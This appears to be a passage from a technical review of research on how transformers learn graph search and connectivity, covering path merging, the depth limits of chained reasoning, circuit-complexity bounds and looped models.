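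3. They do the same in the earlier layers, looking for effects on the answer or on the important operations in the last layer.
4. For each important operation, they find out what it depends on. They replace one node label in the input with an unused label, or blank out one position, and check whether the match between query and key changes.
5. Starting from layer 1, they keep only the operations whose required information could have arrived through earlier operations that they have already explained. They then discard any that don't lead to the output.

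Path merging counts as explaining an input if every node on the correct path has an unbroken series of merges carrying it from the first layer to the final position in the last layer. The team tested this on 2,000 inputs, 100 from the naive set and 100 for each lookahead from 1 to 19. For the model with full balanced training, path merging explained between 92% and 99% of the inputs in each group. For an untrained model with random weights, it explained 5% of the inputs in the naive and lookahead-1 groups and none of the rest, so the method does not simply find merges in any network.

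Path merging can explain an input that the model answers incorrectly, though. At a lookahead of 5, the naively trained model was right only 26% of the time, but the method found path merging in 88% of its inputs. At a lookahead of 19, the model trained on lookaheads up to 12 answered at chance, while path merging explained 84% of its inputs. The criterion shows that information about the whole path reached the final position through merges, but not that the model could use it to choose the right branch. Saparov and colleagues also say that other algorithms or heuristics may run alongside path merging on some inputs.

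### Merges that are too small

The sets double only if the model always merges the largest ones available. Saparov and colleagues call such merges maximal. Suppose that in the eight-node chain, position A copies from B instead of C in layer 3, so it reaches only D instead of E. A can still reach H in layer 4 by copying from D, which already reaches H. But if the chain had a ninth node, I, A could not reach it by layer 4. A non-maximal merge can therefore be harmless on the problems a model trains on but cause failure on slightly longer ones.

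The team offers an explanation for why training on lookaheads up to 12 carried over to 14 but not much further. Six layers of maximal merging could in principle cover 32 edges, far more than the training examples needed, so training did not push the model to merge as efficiently as possible. Between 65% and 80% of this model's merges were maximal, depending on the lookahead.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. At a lookahead of 19, 86% of merges were maximal with full balanced training, compared with 78% with training up to a lookahead of 12. The difference in accuracy was much larger, at 0.98 against 0.50. Which merges aren't maximal presumably matters more than how many, and an average doesn't measure that. The naive model fits the explanation better. Its accuracy collapsed from a lookahead of 5 upward, and in that range no more than about a third of its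 merges were maximal.

### Larger graphs and larger models

To test the effect of graph size, Saparov and colleagues kept the model at eight layers and a hidden size of 16 and trained it on balanced graphs of different maximum sizes, up to about 50 nodes. They trained with 14 random seeds for each size. They counted a run as successful if it reached 99.5% accuracy on its training data within 236 million examples. The share of successful runs fell toward zero as the graphs grew.

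They then kept the maximum graph size at 31 nodes and varied the model from 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters, mainly by making it wider. All the models first plateaued at a high loss. Larger models reached this plateau sooner, but there was no visible relation between model size and the amount of further training needed to fully solve the task. A version with a causal mask and the position encoding common in current language models gave similar results.

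The main difficulty thus seems to be finding the algorithm during training, since even a small model can carry it out. The results are weaker evidence about scale in general, because each model size had only four seeds, the outcome varied a lot between seeds, and the largest model was tiny compared with typical language models. The paper leaves open the possibility that much larger models might do better.

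### Writing out the search

Saparov and colleagues also tested two ways of letting the model write out intermediate steps.

In the first, the model carries out depth-first search. It receives the graph and the nodes visited so far, and predicts which node to visit next. Three layers were enough to learn this on every graph size tested, but learning still got harder as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 35 nodes, larger models needed fewer examples but used more computation in total, because each example required more. Long jumps back from a dead end are rare in training data. Inserting random padding between the visited nodes taught the model to make longer jumps, but it didn't help with larger graphs.

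The second method, selection-inference, splits each step in two. The model first selects a visited node that still has an unvisited child, then names one such child. Four-layer models also had difficulty with this as graphs grew, and on graphs of up to 45 nodes a larger model did not help. The models selected nodes well but were poor at naming an unvisited child, which is surprising because that takes only one edge lookup and a check against the list of visited nodes. Long chains of steps can't be the only problem if a single local step becomes hard to learn in a large graph.

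Theoretical results are more encouraging for depth-first search. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a two-layer transformer can perform it with a size that grows roughly in proportion to the number of nodes, N, whereas a single layer needs a size that grows with N² on dense graphs. (Size here is the number of heads times the width times the numerical precision.) They also prove that, under an idealized, continuous form of training, the two-layer model can learn the procedure from suitable written examples and apply it to new graphs.

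Much larger models that write out their reasoning have also run into limits. Rameshkumar and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1. On the hard NLGraph problems, which have small lookaheads, they scored 99% and 96%. On graphs with lookaheads of up to 800, their accuracy dropped abruptly at some point. Both models date from early 2025, so the exact point of failure is weak evidence about current systems.

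### Can other training methods fix the scaling problem?

In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) also found that small transformers have more trouble learning to search as graphs grow. Frydenlund credits the success of Saparov and colleagues on smaller graphs to the variety of shapes and lengths in their data, because short problems teach the model pieces of longer ones. On star-shaped graphs, Frydenlund got models to learn with several methods that break up the task in this way, such as hiding some of the earlier path nodes during training or mixing path lengths, but none scaled well. Frydenlund also cautions against treating graph search as a stand-in for search in general, since the difficulty may come from these particular experimental settings.

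Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) partly disagree with the claim that model size doesn't help. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, they trained models of several sizes on star graphs and found that larger ones generally needed fewer examples. One difference is that their models learned to predict the tokens of the graph description as well as the path. Their next-token models reached near-perfect accuracy in most settings with this extra training signal, but failed to converge on 50 million examples without it. Since their graphs were also simpler, it isn't clear which difference explains the benefit of size.

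Trainin and colleagues also tried a diffusion objective, in which the model starts from a fully masked answer and can fill in its tokens in any order. On star graphs, diffusion models learned to start at the goal and fill in the path backward, one edge at a time, and they needed far fewer examples than next-token models as the graphs grew. Working backward avoids the need for deep lookahead but does not make the model better at it. The advantage disappeared when the diffusion models had to predict only the first step away from the center.

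Model size also helps when a graph's layout makes reachability easy to check. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, trained models on a single fixed graph that never appeared in the prompt and asked whether one node could be reached from another. Larger models did better on grids but showed no comparable gain on sets of disconnected chains. In these grids, a path exists exactly when each of the goal's coordinates is at least as large as the start's. A model that has learned the coordinates can compare them, so the improvement on grids need not involve chaining.

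One of the two remedies Saparov and colleagues suggested was a curriculum, in which training moves from easy problems to hard ones. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes a simplified model that moves through a tree step by step and learns from success or failure. After training on trees of depth 1, the model still fails on deeper trees because it rarely moves back up once it has tried all the children of a node below the root. A second round of training on trees of depth 2 teaches it to do this, and it can then search deeper trees as well. This curriculum teaches depth-first search one move at a time, so it leaves open whether a curriculum would help with path merging inside a single pass.

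The other suggestion was a looped transformer, which runs the same layer or block of layers repeatedly. An ordinary transformer has to learn merging separately in each layer, while a looped one could learn it once and reuse it. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) proves that a one-layer looped transformer can answer every reachability question about a graph, with a number of loops that grows logarithmically with the size of the graph. In each loop, attention joins the paths found so far, much as in maximal path merging. The proof uses hand-constructed weights, so it doesn't show that training would find them.

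Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, studied what a simplified looped model learns when trained to decide which nodes of an undirected graph are connected. They trained it with three loops on separate paths of four nodes each. With six loops and no further training, it gave perfect answers on paths of 16 nodes. Fewer loops left some connected nodes unlinked, but more loops also caused errors. Because training used a fixed number of loops, the learned rule also linked every pair of nodes very weakly, even those on separate paths. Each further loop strengthened these links relative to the real ones, until the model reported connections between separate paths.

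## Graph connectivity and how training data selects an algorithm or a shortcut

A transformer with enough layers to run an exact chain of local rules can still learn a cruder method if its training data favors that method. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu et al., 2026) studies this in models that decide which nodes of a graph are connected. It shows how far the exact method can reach and which training graphs favor each method.

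### Perfect on random graphs, near zero on two chains

The graphs are undirected, so a path can follow an edge either way, and two nodes are connected if any path joins them. The model receives the graph as a table of ones and zeros, with one row per node, and predicts whether each pair of nodes is connected, for all pairs at once. The training graphs have 20 nodes, and each possible edge is present with a probability of 8%, so a node has about 1.5 neighbors on average. The model's output for a graph counts as correct only if all 400 entries of the table are right.

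Ye and colleagues trained a standard two-layer transformer on a billion of these graphs, each shown only once. It was almost perfect on new random graphs. More than 10⁵⁷ graphs of this size are possible, so it could not have memorized them. They then tested it on 20-node graphs made of either two separate ten-node chains or two separate ten-node cliques (groups in which every node has an edge to every other). Accuracy fell to nearly zero on both. They tried many other training settings and added layers, but every model failed in the same way.

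Both tests should have been easy. In the cliques, every connected pair shares an edge, so the input table is already the answer. In a chain of ten nodes, the two ends are nine edges apart, which is the maximum distance two layers can handle.

### How one layer triples the reach

To explain the failure, Ye and colleagues analyzed a simplified model called a disentangled transformer. It appends each layer's output to the residual stream as new columns instead of adding it, so every earlier result stays separate. It has no feed-forward layers. Earlier work showed that any standard attention-only transformer can be rewritten in this form.

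Let A be the table of edges, with ones on the diagonal so that each node counts as its own neighbor. The entry for nodes u and v in the matrix power Aᵏ is positive exactly when u and v are at most k edges apart. If h is the model's current table and n the number of nodes, an attention layer computes

Attn(h) = (1/n) · ReLU(h W hᵀ) · h

where W contains the learned weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The table h appears three times, as the queries, the keys and the content that the layer copies. If h contains Aᵐ and W is the identity matrix, the result contains Aᵐ · Aᵐ · Aᵐ = A³ᵐ. The input contains A itself, so after L layers the model has reached a distance of 3ᴸ.

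A chain of nodes labeled A to J shows the same process step by step. At first, A's row lists A and B, while C's row lists B, C and D. The two rows overlap at B, so in layer 1 A attends to C and copies its row, which extends A's reach to D. Meanwhile, G's row grows to cover D through J. In layer 2, the rows of A and G overlap at D, so A copies G's row and reaches J, nine edges away.

The path merging described in the previous section only doubles the distance, because each position copies from a node at the edge of its own set. Here a position can copy from a node outside its set, as long as their sets overlap. This is safe in an undirected graph but not in a directed one, where two nodes can both reach a third even if neither can reach the other. Their sets of reachable nodes can therefore overlap without there being a path between them.

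### The capacity theorem

A graph's diameter here is the longest distance between any two nodes joined by a path, where distance is the length of the shortest such path. Ye and colleagues define a model's capacity as the largest diameter d for which some choice of weights gives perfect answers on every graph of diameter d or less. They prove that an L-layer disentangled transformer has a capacity of 3ᴸ, so two layers can handle diameters up to 9 and three layers can handle diameters up to 27.

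The construction above, with W as the identity matrix in every layer, is one half of the proof. The other half shows that any such model fails on some graph of diameter 3ᴸ + 1, assuming that no weight is negative and that the graph has at least (7/3) · 3ᴸ + 2 nodes (23 for two layers and 65 for three).

The argument has two cases. In the first, some layer gives a positive score to two nodes that are not connected. Because all the weights are nonnegative, later layers cannot cancel this error, and it reaches the output. Only a limited number of edges cause the error, so one can keep those edges and build a chain of 3ᴸ + 1 edges from the remaining nodes. The resulting graph has the required diameter, and the model gets it wrong. In the second case, no layer makes such an error. Each layer then spreads information to at most three times its previous distance, so the model misses the connection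 between the two ends of the chain.

Trained models had the same limit even though Ye and colleagues did not force the models' weights to be nonnegative. A two-layer disentangled model, trained on 24-node graphs, was more than 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 edges apart and unreliable beyond that. For a three-layer model trained on 64-node graphs, the limit was 27 edges. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9, though with a looser accuracy threshold of 95%. These tests group pairs by distance, which leaves out pairs with no path between them, so a model can pass the tests and still predict false connections.

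### Counting shared neighbors or counting edges

The node labels are arbitrary, so relabeling a graph should relabel the answer and change nothing else. Ye and colleagues prove that if every layer has this symmetry and no weight is negative, each n × n block of W must have the form aI + bJ. I is the identity matrix and J is a matrix of ones. When such a block acts on the table of edges, the attention score for nodes u and v is

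score(u, v) = a · (number of neighbors u and v share) + b · (degree of u) · (degree of v)

where a node's degree is its number of neighbors, again counting itself. The first term is the overlap test from the example above. Ye and colleagues call it the algorithmic channel, because repeating it over several layers computes powers of A. The second term is the heuristic channel. It ignores which nodes the edges lead to and scores a pair highly if both nodes have many edges.

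This heuristic works fairly well on sparse random graphs, which often have one large connected part and several small ones. A node with many neighbors is probably in the large part, so two such nodes are probably connected. The two test graphs do not follow this pattern.

| Pair of nodes | Connected? | Shared neighbors | Product of degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same clique | Yes | 10 | 100 |
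| In different cliques | No | 0 | 100 |
| At opposite ends of one chain | Yes | 0 | 4 |
| In the middle of different chains | No | 0 | 9 |

In the cliques, the product of degrees is 100 for every pair, so a model that relied on it would have to label all the pairs connected or none of them, and would get half of its 400 answers wrong either way. In the chains the product is misleading, because it is higher for two unconnected middle nodes than for the connected ends of a single chain. The count of shared neighbors separates the cliques in the first layer. For the ends of a chain that count is still zero in the first layer, and the model needs a second layer to find the connection.

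Models with one, two and three layers, trained from random weights with no symmetry imposed, also ended up close to the form aI + bJ. Ye and colleagues also prove that a model can't reach its full capacity while keeping any of the heuristic channel in the part of W that affects its answers. The remaining question is what makes training reduce b or keep it.

### Two phases of training

Ye and colleagues tracked both channels in a one-layer model trained on 8-node graphs. Both channels grew for roughly the first 200 of 10,000 steps. After that, the algorithmic channel kept growing, while the heuristic one shrank but did not disappear.

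Their analysis explains this with a formula for how the loss changes when b increases slightly:

change in loss ∝ average of [ Σ D(u,v) over unconnected pairs − Σ ((1 − φ(u,v)) / φ(u,v)) · D(u,v) over connected pairs ]

Here φ is the model's current probability that a pair is connected, and D, which is never negative, is how fast the pair's score rises with b. Training increases b if the result is negative and reduces it if the result is positive.

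The weight (1 − φ)/φ changes greatly during training. A connected pair has a weight of 9 when the model gives it a probability of 0.1, and about 0.01 when the probability is 0.99. At the start, the model assigns too low a probability to nearly all connected pairs, so the second sum is large and b grows. The heuristic then helps with many easy pairs and does little harm. Once the model is confident about those pairs, their weights shrink, and the false connections in the first sum begin to matter.

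Whether b keeps growing depends on the training graphs. In a connected graph, every pair of nodes is connected, so the first sum is empty and the heuristic can't make a mistake. If the graph is also within capacity, the algorithmic channel soon gets all its pairs right, and there is little left to gain from increasing b. But if a two-layer model trains on a single chain of 11 nodes, the ends are ten edges apart, and the algorithmic channel gives them a score of exactly zero however large a becomes. Only the heuristic channel can raise that score, and the pair keeps a very large weight until the score rises. Connected graphs beyond capacity therefore keep increasing b.

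Disconnected graphs push the other way, because the heuristic gives positive scores to pairs in separate parts. If these errors outweigh the remaining gains on connected pairs, b must be zero wherever training settles. The theorem assumes this condition and doesn't derive it from the share of graphs within capacity, so the theory predicts the direction of each push but not how many over-long graphs the training data can include before the condition fails.

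The theorem about individual graphs doesn't fit the original puzzle neatly. With 20 nodes and an edge probability of 8%, about four nodes per graph have no neighbors, so connected graphs are very rare. Most of the over-long paths must have come from disconnected graphs that contain one long component. Such graphs push b in both directions, and the theorem doesn't determine which effect is stronger. The main evidence that over-long paths caused the failure therefore comes from experiments that removed them.

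Yang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their looped model, where each loop also triples the reach. After training with K loops, the model's output combines a part that depends on the graph with a uniform part that treats all pairs alike. The best weight for the graph-dependent part is κ / (κ + δ), where κ is the average number of separate components beyond the first and δ measures the average error left after 3ᴷ steps along the graph. This weight rises when the training graphs have more separate components and falls when they contain connections too long for the model to resolve. The uniform part causes the false connections described earlier.

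### Training only on graphs within capacity

As a remedy, Ye and colleagues tried removing every graph with a diameter above 3ᴸ from the training data. In the one-layer model, this raised the algorithmic channel's share of the weights to nearly 100% and kept the heuristic channel from growing.

The standard two-layer transformer from the original puzzle also did better on unfamiliar graphs when the hardest examples were removed from its training data. Trained only on 20-node random graphs with a diameter of at most 9, it learned to handle the two chains, which are at the limit of what it can do, and it improved on the two cliques. This model has no separate channels to measure, but the change in its test results is what the theory predicts.

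The training data doesn't have to exclude every over-long graph. Ye and colleagues varied the proportion of these graphs and tested disentangled models on two chains. The models still answered perfectly as long as the algorithmic channel made up more than roughly 90% of the weights. A small b presumably adds too little to an unconnected pair's score to change the answer.

Removing too many long graphs also causes trouble. A one-layer model has a capacity of 3, and Ye and colleagues trained such models on 8-node graphs with different limits on the diameter:

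- With a limit of 2, the models could solve two chains of length 2 but not two chains of length 3.
- With a limit of 3, they did well on both, for a range of edge probabilities.
- With a limit of 4, they struggled on both.

The training data thus has to include graphs exactly at capacity, because otherwise nothing in training requires the model to use its full reach. Saparov and colleagues gave much the same explanation for why their path-merging models did poorly on lookaheads longer than those in training.

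This may help explain why adding layers did not solve the original puzzle. With three layers the capacity is 27, while the longest possible distance in a 20-node graph is 19. Every training graph is then within capacity, so over-long graphs can't have caused the failure, but no graph is at capacity either. This explanation is incomplete because the models limited to a diameter of 2 solved chains of that length, while the deeper models failed even on two cliques, which need a reach of only one edge. Greater depth can also make training harder. In one of Yang and colleagues' comparisons, looped models trained with up to four loops reached the best solution, while those with six or eight loops stayed close to their starting loss.

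Maltoni and Ferrara's model failed at a similar reachability task, probably because it received only one yes-or-no answer per tree. Ye and colleagues' models receive the right answer for every pair of nodes in each graph, including many easy pairs that are only one or two edges apart.

The remedy is harder to apply outside such tasks because it requires knowing both how many steps the model can chain and how many each training example needs. A short program can compute how many steps a graph example needs, but ordinary text has no comparable measure.

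### Connectivity stored in the weights

In all the experiments above, the model receives a new graph each time and has to work out the connections from its edges. In Roy and Saparov's experiments, the graph is fixed and never appears in the input. Their four-layer models learned from separate examples, each with two node labels and a "Y" or "N" for whether a path leads from the first to the second. For the test, they held out some connected pairs that were more than one edge apart, the same pairs in reverse, and some pairs with no path in either direction.

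On two-dimensional grids with 50 to 800 nodes, where a path exists exactly when neither coordinate has to decrease, test accuracy approached 100%. Graphs made of separate chains were harder. With ten chains, accuracy was close to 60% for 50 nodes and 80% for 100 nodes, and it approached 100% only with 200 or more. At 100 nodes, models did well with one or five chains and worse with 10, 15 or 20. Making the models wider didn't help with the larger numbers of chains, but increasing the graph to 400 nodes did.

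Separate chains have a simple low-dimensional layout from which a model can read off the connections, although Roy and Saparov suggest that such chains are difficult because they lack one. Their example is a graph with the chains A→B→C and D→E→F. One number per node is not enough, because for any two numbers one is at least as large as the other, so some pair from different chains would look connected. Two numbers are enough if A, B and C are placed at (0, 10), (1, 11) and (2, 12), and D, E and F at (10, 0), (11, 1) and (12, 2). Both coordinates then rise along a chain, while between nodes in different chains one coordinate rises and the other falls. The same method works for any number of chains, so the difficulty must lie in learning the layout.

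Their other explanation, a shortage of useful examples, fits the results better. In a chain of five nodes, each node is connected to only four others, which gives the model little information about where that node belongs. In a chain of 20, each node is connected to 19 others. The same explanation fits grids with more dimensions. At 100 nodes, five-dimensional grids were much harder to learn than one-dimensional ones, and increasing the grid to 400 nodes helped more than widening the model. Larger graphs made learning harder in the previous section, where the model had to solve the graph from scratch in each prompt. Here, a larger graph provides more training data about the same nodes.

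Roy and Saparov inferred that the models use coordinates from their accuracy, without examining their activations. If they are right, the limit of 3ᴸ doesn't apply, because comparing coordinates takes no more steps for distant nodes than for close ones. However, what a model learned would then be useful only for the graph it was trained on.

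## How the number of layers limits the number of chained steps

Models with the same number of layers can follow paths of very different lengths. The six-layer tree model climbs at most five edges, while six layers of the simplified model that Ye and colleagues analyzed could in principle connect nodes 729 edges apart. The difference comes from how far each layer extends the previous layer's results.

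### Adding, doubling and tripling

Suppose a position in the prompt already holds everything within r edges of its node. If the next layer looks up a single edge, the reach grows to r + 1. The tree model climbs this way, and each lookup gains at most one step because each entry in the edge list contains at most one edge. If the next layer instead copies from a position that has also reached r edges, the reach grows to 2r.

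The models in the connectivity study triple their reach because they compare whole sets of nodes. Two sets of radius r can overlap when their centers are 2r edges apart, and copying the other set adds another r, for a total reach of 3r.

Attention allows these jumps because it can link any two positions, whether or not their nodes share an edge. Graph neural networks usually pass messages only along the edges of the input graph. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) cites a proof that such networks need far more layers than transformers to decide whether part of a graph is connected. At modest widths, their depth must grow roughly with the fourth root of the number of edges. A transformer's depth has to grow only with the logarithm of the graph's diameter.

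Sanford and colleagues also studied doubling in a task that extends the mechanism for repeated sequences. The model finds the previous occurrence of the last token and moves to the token that followed it. It repeats this from each new position, for k hops in total. In one of their examples, the sequence b a e b c a b e b d e a, the a before the final one is in sixth place and is followed by b, so one hop leads to that b. The previous b is in fourth place and is followed by c, so two hops lead to c.

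A transformer with one head per layer can provably make k hops with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers (the brackets mean rounding down). The first two layers make one hop. Each position then stores a pointer to the place it has reached, and each further layer roughly doubles the number of hops by reading the pointer stored at that place. Six layers are enough for 31 hops, and this construction uses a seventh for 32.

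Trained models followed the same pattern. Sanford and colleagues trained models with two to six layers on sequences of 100 tokens, with 0 to 16 hops. The six-layer model did well on up to 16 hops, the five-layer model on up to 8, and the four-layer model on up to 4. The attention patterns also matched the intermediate pointers in the proof, which is some evidence that the models had learned a similar method.

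### One layer, two layers and looking ahead

Doubling can also help a model that writes out a depth-first search, because it lets the model check whether a branch leads to the goal before entering it. Ma and Sojoudi worked out what a transformer needs for such a search and checked all their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step.

The bound for a single layer concerns one basic step. The prompt lists M edges and then names a node with exactly one outgoing edge, and the model must give the node at the other end. This is hard for one layer because the two ends of an edge are separate tokens, and attention has to select among the end tokens before any of them contains information about the start of its edge.

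The proof turns this into a two-player game. Alice encodes M bits in the end tokens of the M edges. Bob chooses one of the edges and changes its start to the node in the question. If the model is always right, its answer reveals whichever bit Bob chose. Alice's tokens can send only a limited summary through each head, so the heads together must be able to carry on the order of M bits. Dense graphs with N nodes have on the order of N² edges, so the layer's size (heads times width times precision) must grow with N².

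With two layers, a size of about N log N is enough. Layer 1 copies the start of each edge to its end token, as in the tree model. In layer 2, one head raises the scores of the current node's children and cancels the scores of those already visited. Another head attends to the written moves into and out of the current node. Each trip to a child and back cancels out, leaving the node from which the search first arrived. That node scores lower than an unvisited child, so the model returns to it only when no unvisited child remains.

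The size can't be much smaller than this, because the model has to distinguish 2ᴺ possible sets of visited nodes. Ma and Sojoudi stress that they claim a gap between one layer and two only in width, not in the number of parameters or the running time.

A model with k layers, where k is at least 3, can be built to look 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps ahead. Layer 1 prepares the edges, and layer 2 collects each node's neighbors. Each of the next k − 3 layers doubles the radius of this neighborhood, and the last layer chooses the move. With six layers, the radius grows from 1 to 8, and the move to the child adds one more step, for 9 in total.

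If an unvisited child leads to the goal within this distance, the model moves to that child. Otherwise it continues the ordinary search. When several children qualify, it moves to the one with the lowest label, which may not be the closest to the goal. The construction therefore doesn't guarantee a shortest path or an exponentially faster search in the worst case.

### What six layers reach

The table compares these results with those from earlier sections.

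| Task | Growth per layer | Reach of L layers | Six layers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing a tree | Adds 1 | L − 1 edges | 5 | Measured on a trained six-layer model |
| Looking ahead in depth-first search | Doubles | 1 + 2ᴸ⁻³ steps | 9 | Theorem |
| Hopping between repeated tokens | Doubles | 2ᴸ⁻¹ − 1 hops | 31 | Theorem; a trained model managed 16, the most tested |
| Merging sets of reachable nodes | Doubles | 2ᴸ⁻¹ edges | 32 | Calculated from the proposed algorithm; a trained model managed a lookahead of 20, the most tested |
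| Connectivity in undirected graphs | Triples | 3ᴸ edges | 729 | Theorem for a simplified model; measurements agree at two and three layers |

The theorems behind the figures of 9 and 31 show that a suitable model exists, so a better construction might chain more steps with the same six layers. Only the figure of 729 has a matching proof that the model cannot chain more, and that proof assumes no weight is negative.

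A limit on depth also does little to restrict what a transformer can compute unless width is limited too. Sanford and colleagues point out that if the vector at one position is as wide as the input is long, one layer can gather the entire input there. The feed-forward part could then do the rest of the computation, if it can compute any function.

### Constant depth and the class TC0

A more general approach compares transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates with yes-or-no outputs. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) defines the class TC0 as the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays the same however long the input is, and whose number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input's length. Some of the gates can take a majority vote over their inputs.

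*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) builds on the pair's earlier proof that TC0 circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers. This remains true if the transformer's width grows polynomially with input length, or if the input includes polynomially many blank tokens as extra working space. Researchers generally believe that TC0 circuits can't solve graph connectivity. If so, every fixed-depth transformer will fail on some sufficiently large graphs, however it is trained.

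The depth doesn't have to grow much, though. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that keeps a table B of which nodes can reach which others. After ℓ rounds, the entry B(i, j) is true if a path of at most 2^ℓ edges leads from i to j. The next round sets the new entry to true if B(i, k) and B(k, j) are both true for some midpoint node k. For a graph with n nodes, log₂ n rounds, rounded up, are enough.

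Each round takes two layers, and the construction has 18 further layers, 15 of which only compute which nodes each token position represents. The total for n nodes is 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, so the theorem doesn't cover a six-layer model. A model with 32 layers can handle up to 128 nodes, and one with 80 layers can handle up to about 2.1 billion.

The model also needs n³ blank tokens, which is about two million for 128 nodes and 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion, so the larger case is only of theoretical interest. Sanford and colleagues avoid the blank tokens by using wider vectors, and the depth of their construction grows with the logarithm of the diameter instead of the number of nodes.

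Doubling doesn't work for every kind of chain. In a graph, each step depends on only one earlier step, but a rule such as "if A and B, then C" needs two earlier conclusions. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a transformer of logarithmic depth can't decide whether a set of such rules, known as Horn clauses, is satisfiable unless the complexity classes NC and P are equal, which is an open question. NC contains the problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly, and P contains those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

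### Which limits rest on unproved conjectures

Nobody has proved that connectivity lies outside TC0, or even that TC0 is smaller than NC1, a class of circuits whose depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) describes proving strong limits on TC0 circuits in general as a central open problem, and notes that researchers lack strong limits even for circuits with three layers of threshold gates. If TC0 does contain connectivity, this argument against fixed-depth transformers fails.

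Sanford and colleagues base their lower bounds on a different conjecture, which is that a network of many machines with small memories needs a number of message rounds that grows with log N to tell one ring of N nodes from two rings of N/2 nodes. They prove that such a network can simulate each layer of a transformer in a constant number of rounds. If the conjecture is true, a transformer that isn't too wide needs a depth proportional to the logarithm of the graph's diameter to decide connectivity, and proportional to log k to make k hops.

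*Simulations between Strongly Sublinear MPC and Node-Capacitated Clique* (2025) reports that the conjecture is equivalent to the claim that some problems solvable with logarithmic memory need at least a logarithmic number of rounds. It also says that researchers rely on the conjecture because limits are so hard to prove without it.

AI systems solved many open problems in theoretical computer science in 2026, but apparently not these. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalog current as of October 7, lists 40 groups of results in this field, and neither question appears in their titles. Later that month, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). The depth limits don't depend on that hypothesis, but many other hardness results did, so its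 refutation is a reason for some caution about limits that rest on conjectures.

Several narrower limits don't depend on a conjecture, including the one-layer bound for depth-first search, the 3ᴸ limit for models with nonnegative weights, and a limit Sanford and colleagues prove for recurrent networks. Recurrent networks read their input one token at a time and can't use the doubling trick. To make k hops in a sequence of N tokens, they need either k layers or a width on the order of N/k⁶.

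### Shortcuts for step-by-step processes

Doubling also works for some processes that seem to require one step at a time. Suppose someone repeatedly rearranges five cups, and the task is to give their final order. Two moves in a row amount to a single rearrangement, so a model can combine moves 1 and 2 while it combines moves 3 and 4, and then combine the results. Eight moves take three rounds this way, compared with eight steps if the model follows them one by one.

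The same method applies to any finite automaton, a process with a fixed set of states where each input token determines how the state changes. Liu, Ash and colleagues used it in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2023) to construct transformers whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the weights in that construction depend on the input's length, so it is unclear whether a single transformer could use it on inputs of any length. The construction also leaves out the residual stream and relies on unusual position encodings. Their own version includes the residual stream, doesn't need unusual position encodings, and uses the same weights for every length. It needs eight more layers each time the input length doubles, or four if the weights can differ between layers and between lengths.

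To see what training achieves, they trained ordinary transformers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five objects. The models had to give the combined result after every move, for up to 1,024 moves. For each model size, Merrill and Sabharwal took the best of several runs and recorded the largest number of moves, n, at which it was still at least 95% accurate. With the width held at 512, the results fit the formula

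number of layers = 4.8 · log₂ n − 15.8

Doubling the number of moves takes about five more layers. By this formula, six layers can handle about 23 moves and 24 layers about 310. The trained models handled more moves than the theory guarantees, since the construction that uses four layers per doubling covers only 16 moves with 24 layers. Extra width helped much less. In six-layer models, doubling the width added only about seven moves.

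### Writing steps instead of adding layers

A model that writes out its intermediate steps can work with fewer layers. The one-layer model that Yang and colleagues analyzed in 2025 writes out the path up to the root of a tree and then reverses it. On the way up, its first head writes the two nodes of each edge in reverse order, and its second head adds a marker for the direction.

On the way down, the markers direct the first head to the pairs the model wrote on the way up. These pairs contain only nodes on the correct path, so the model never has to choose between two children. If the goal is seven edges from the root, the model writes seven pairs going up and seven going down, doing one lookup per forward pass.

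The proof that training can find this solution assumes that the model starts with all its weights at zero and trains only on trees whose branches are all the same length and whose non-leaf nodes each have two children. With enough training, the model can also solve trees of other shapes and depths, as long as their node labels come from the same set. In an experiment, the error on 1,024 randomly shaped trees fell toward zero after training on trees of depth 3.

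Making hops by writing out intermediate tokens takes more steps than making them through layers. Sanford and colleagues prove that a one-layer model needs at least k written tokens to make k hops, unless its size is on the order of N/k⁶ or more, where N is the length of the prompt. This limit has little practical effect for long chains, because k⁶ grows so quickly. With 31 hops it is almost 900 million, so the limit matters only if the prompt is far longer than 900 million tokens.

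Merrill and Sabharwal compare adding written steps with adding layers as the input length n grows. A fixed-depth model that writes a number of steps proportional to log n can still solve only problems in TC0. If the usual conjectures are true, graph connectivity is outside TC0, so the model must write more steps than that to solve it, whereas a number of layers proportional to log n is enough.

### Reusing layers, and what training finds

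Merrill and Sabharwal's connectivity model is a looped transformer that repeats the same two layers in every round to test possible midpoints. It can handle larger graphs just by running more rounds. Layers add to the residual stream without replacing what is there, so leftover values from one round could interfere with the next. The construction prevents this by adding the negative of each intermediate value once it is no longer needed.

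Trained loops can learn a useful step and still produce errors, such as the false connections in the looped model described earlier. More depth helps only if the errors in each round stay small enough.

Even when suitable weights provably exist, training may not find them. The eight-layer models had enough layers to merge paths across 128 edges, but they often failed to learn search on larger graphs. The hopping models did learn to double their reach. Their training data included every number of hops from 0 to 16, which gave them easy cases to build on. Sanford and colleagues leave open how training finds the doubling method.

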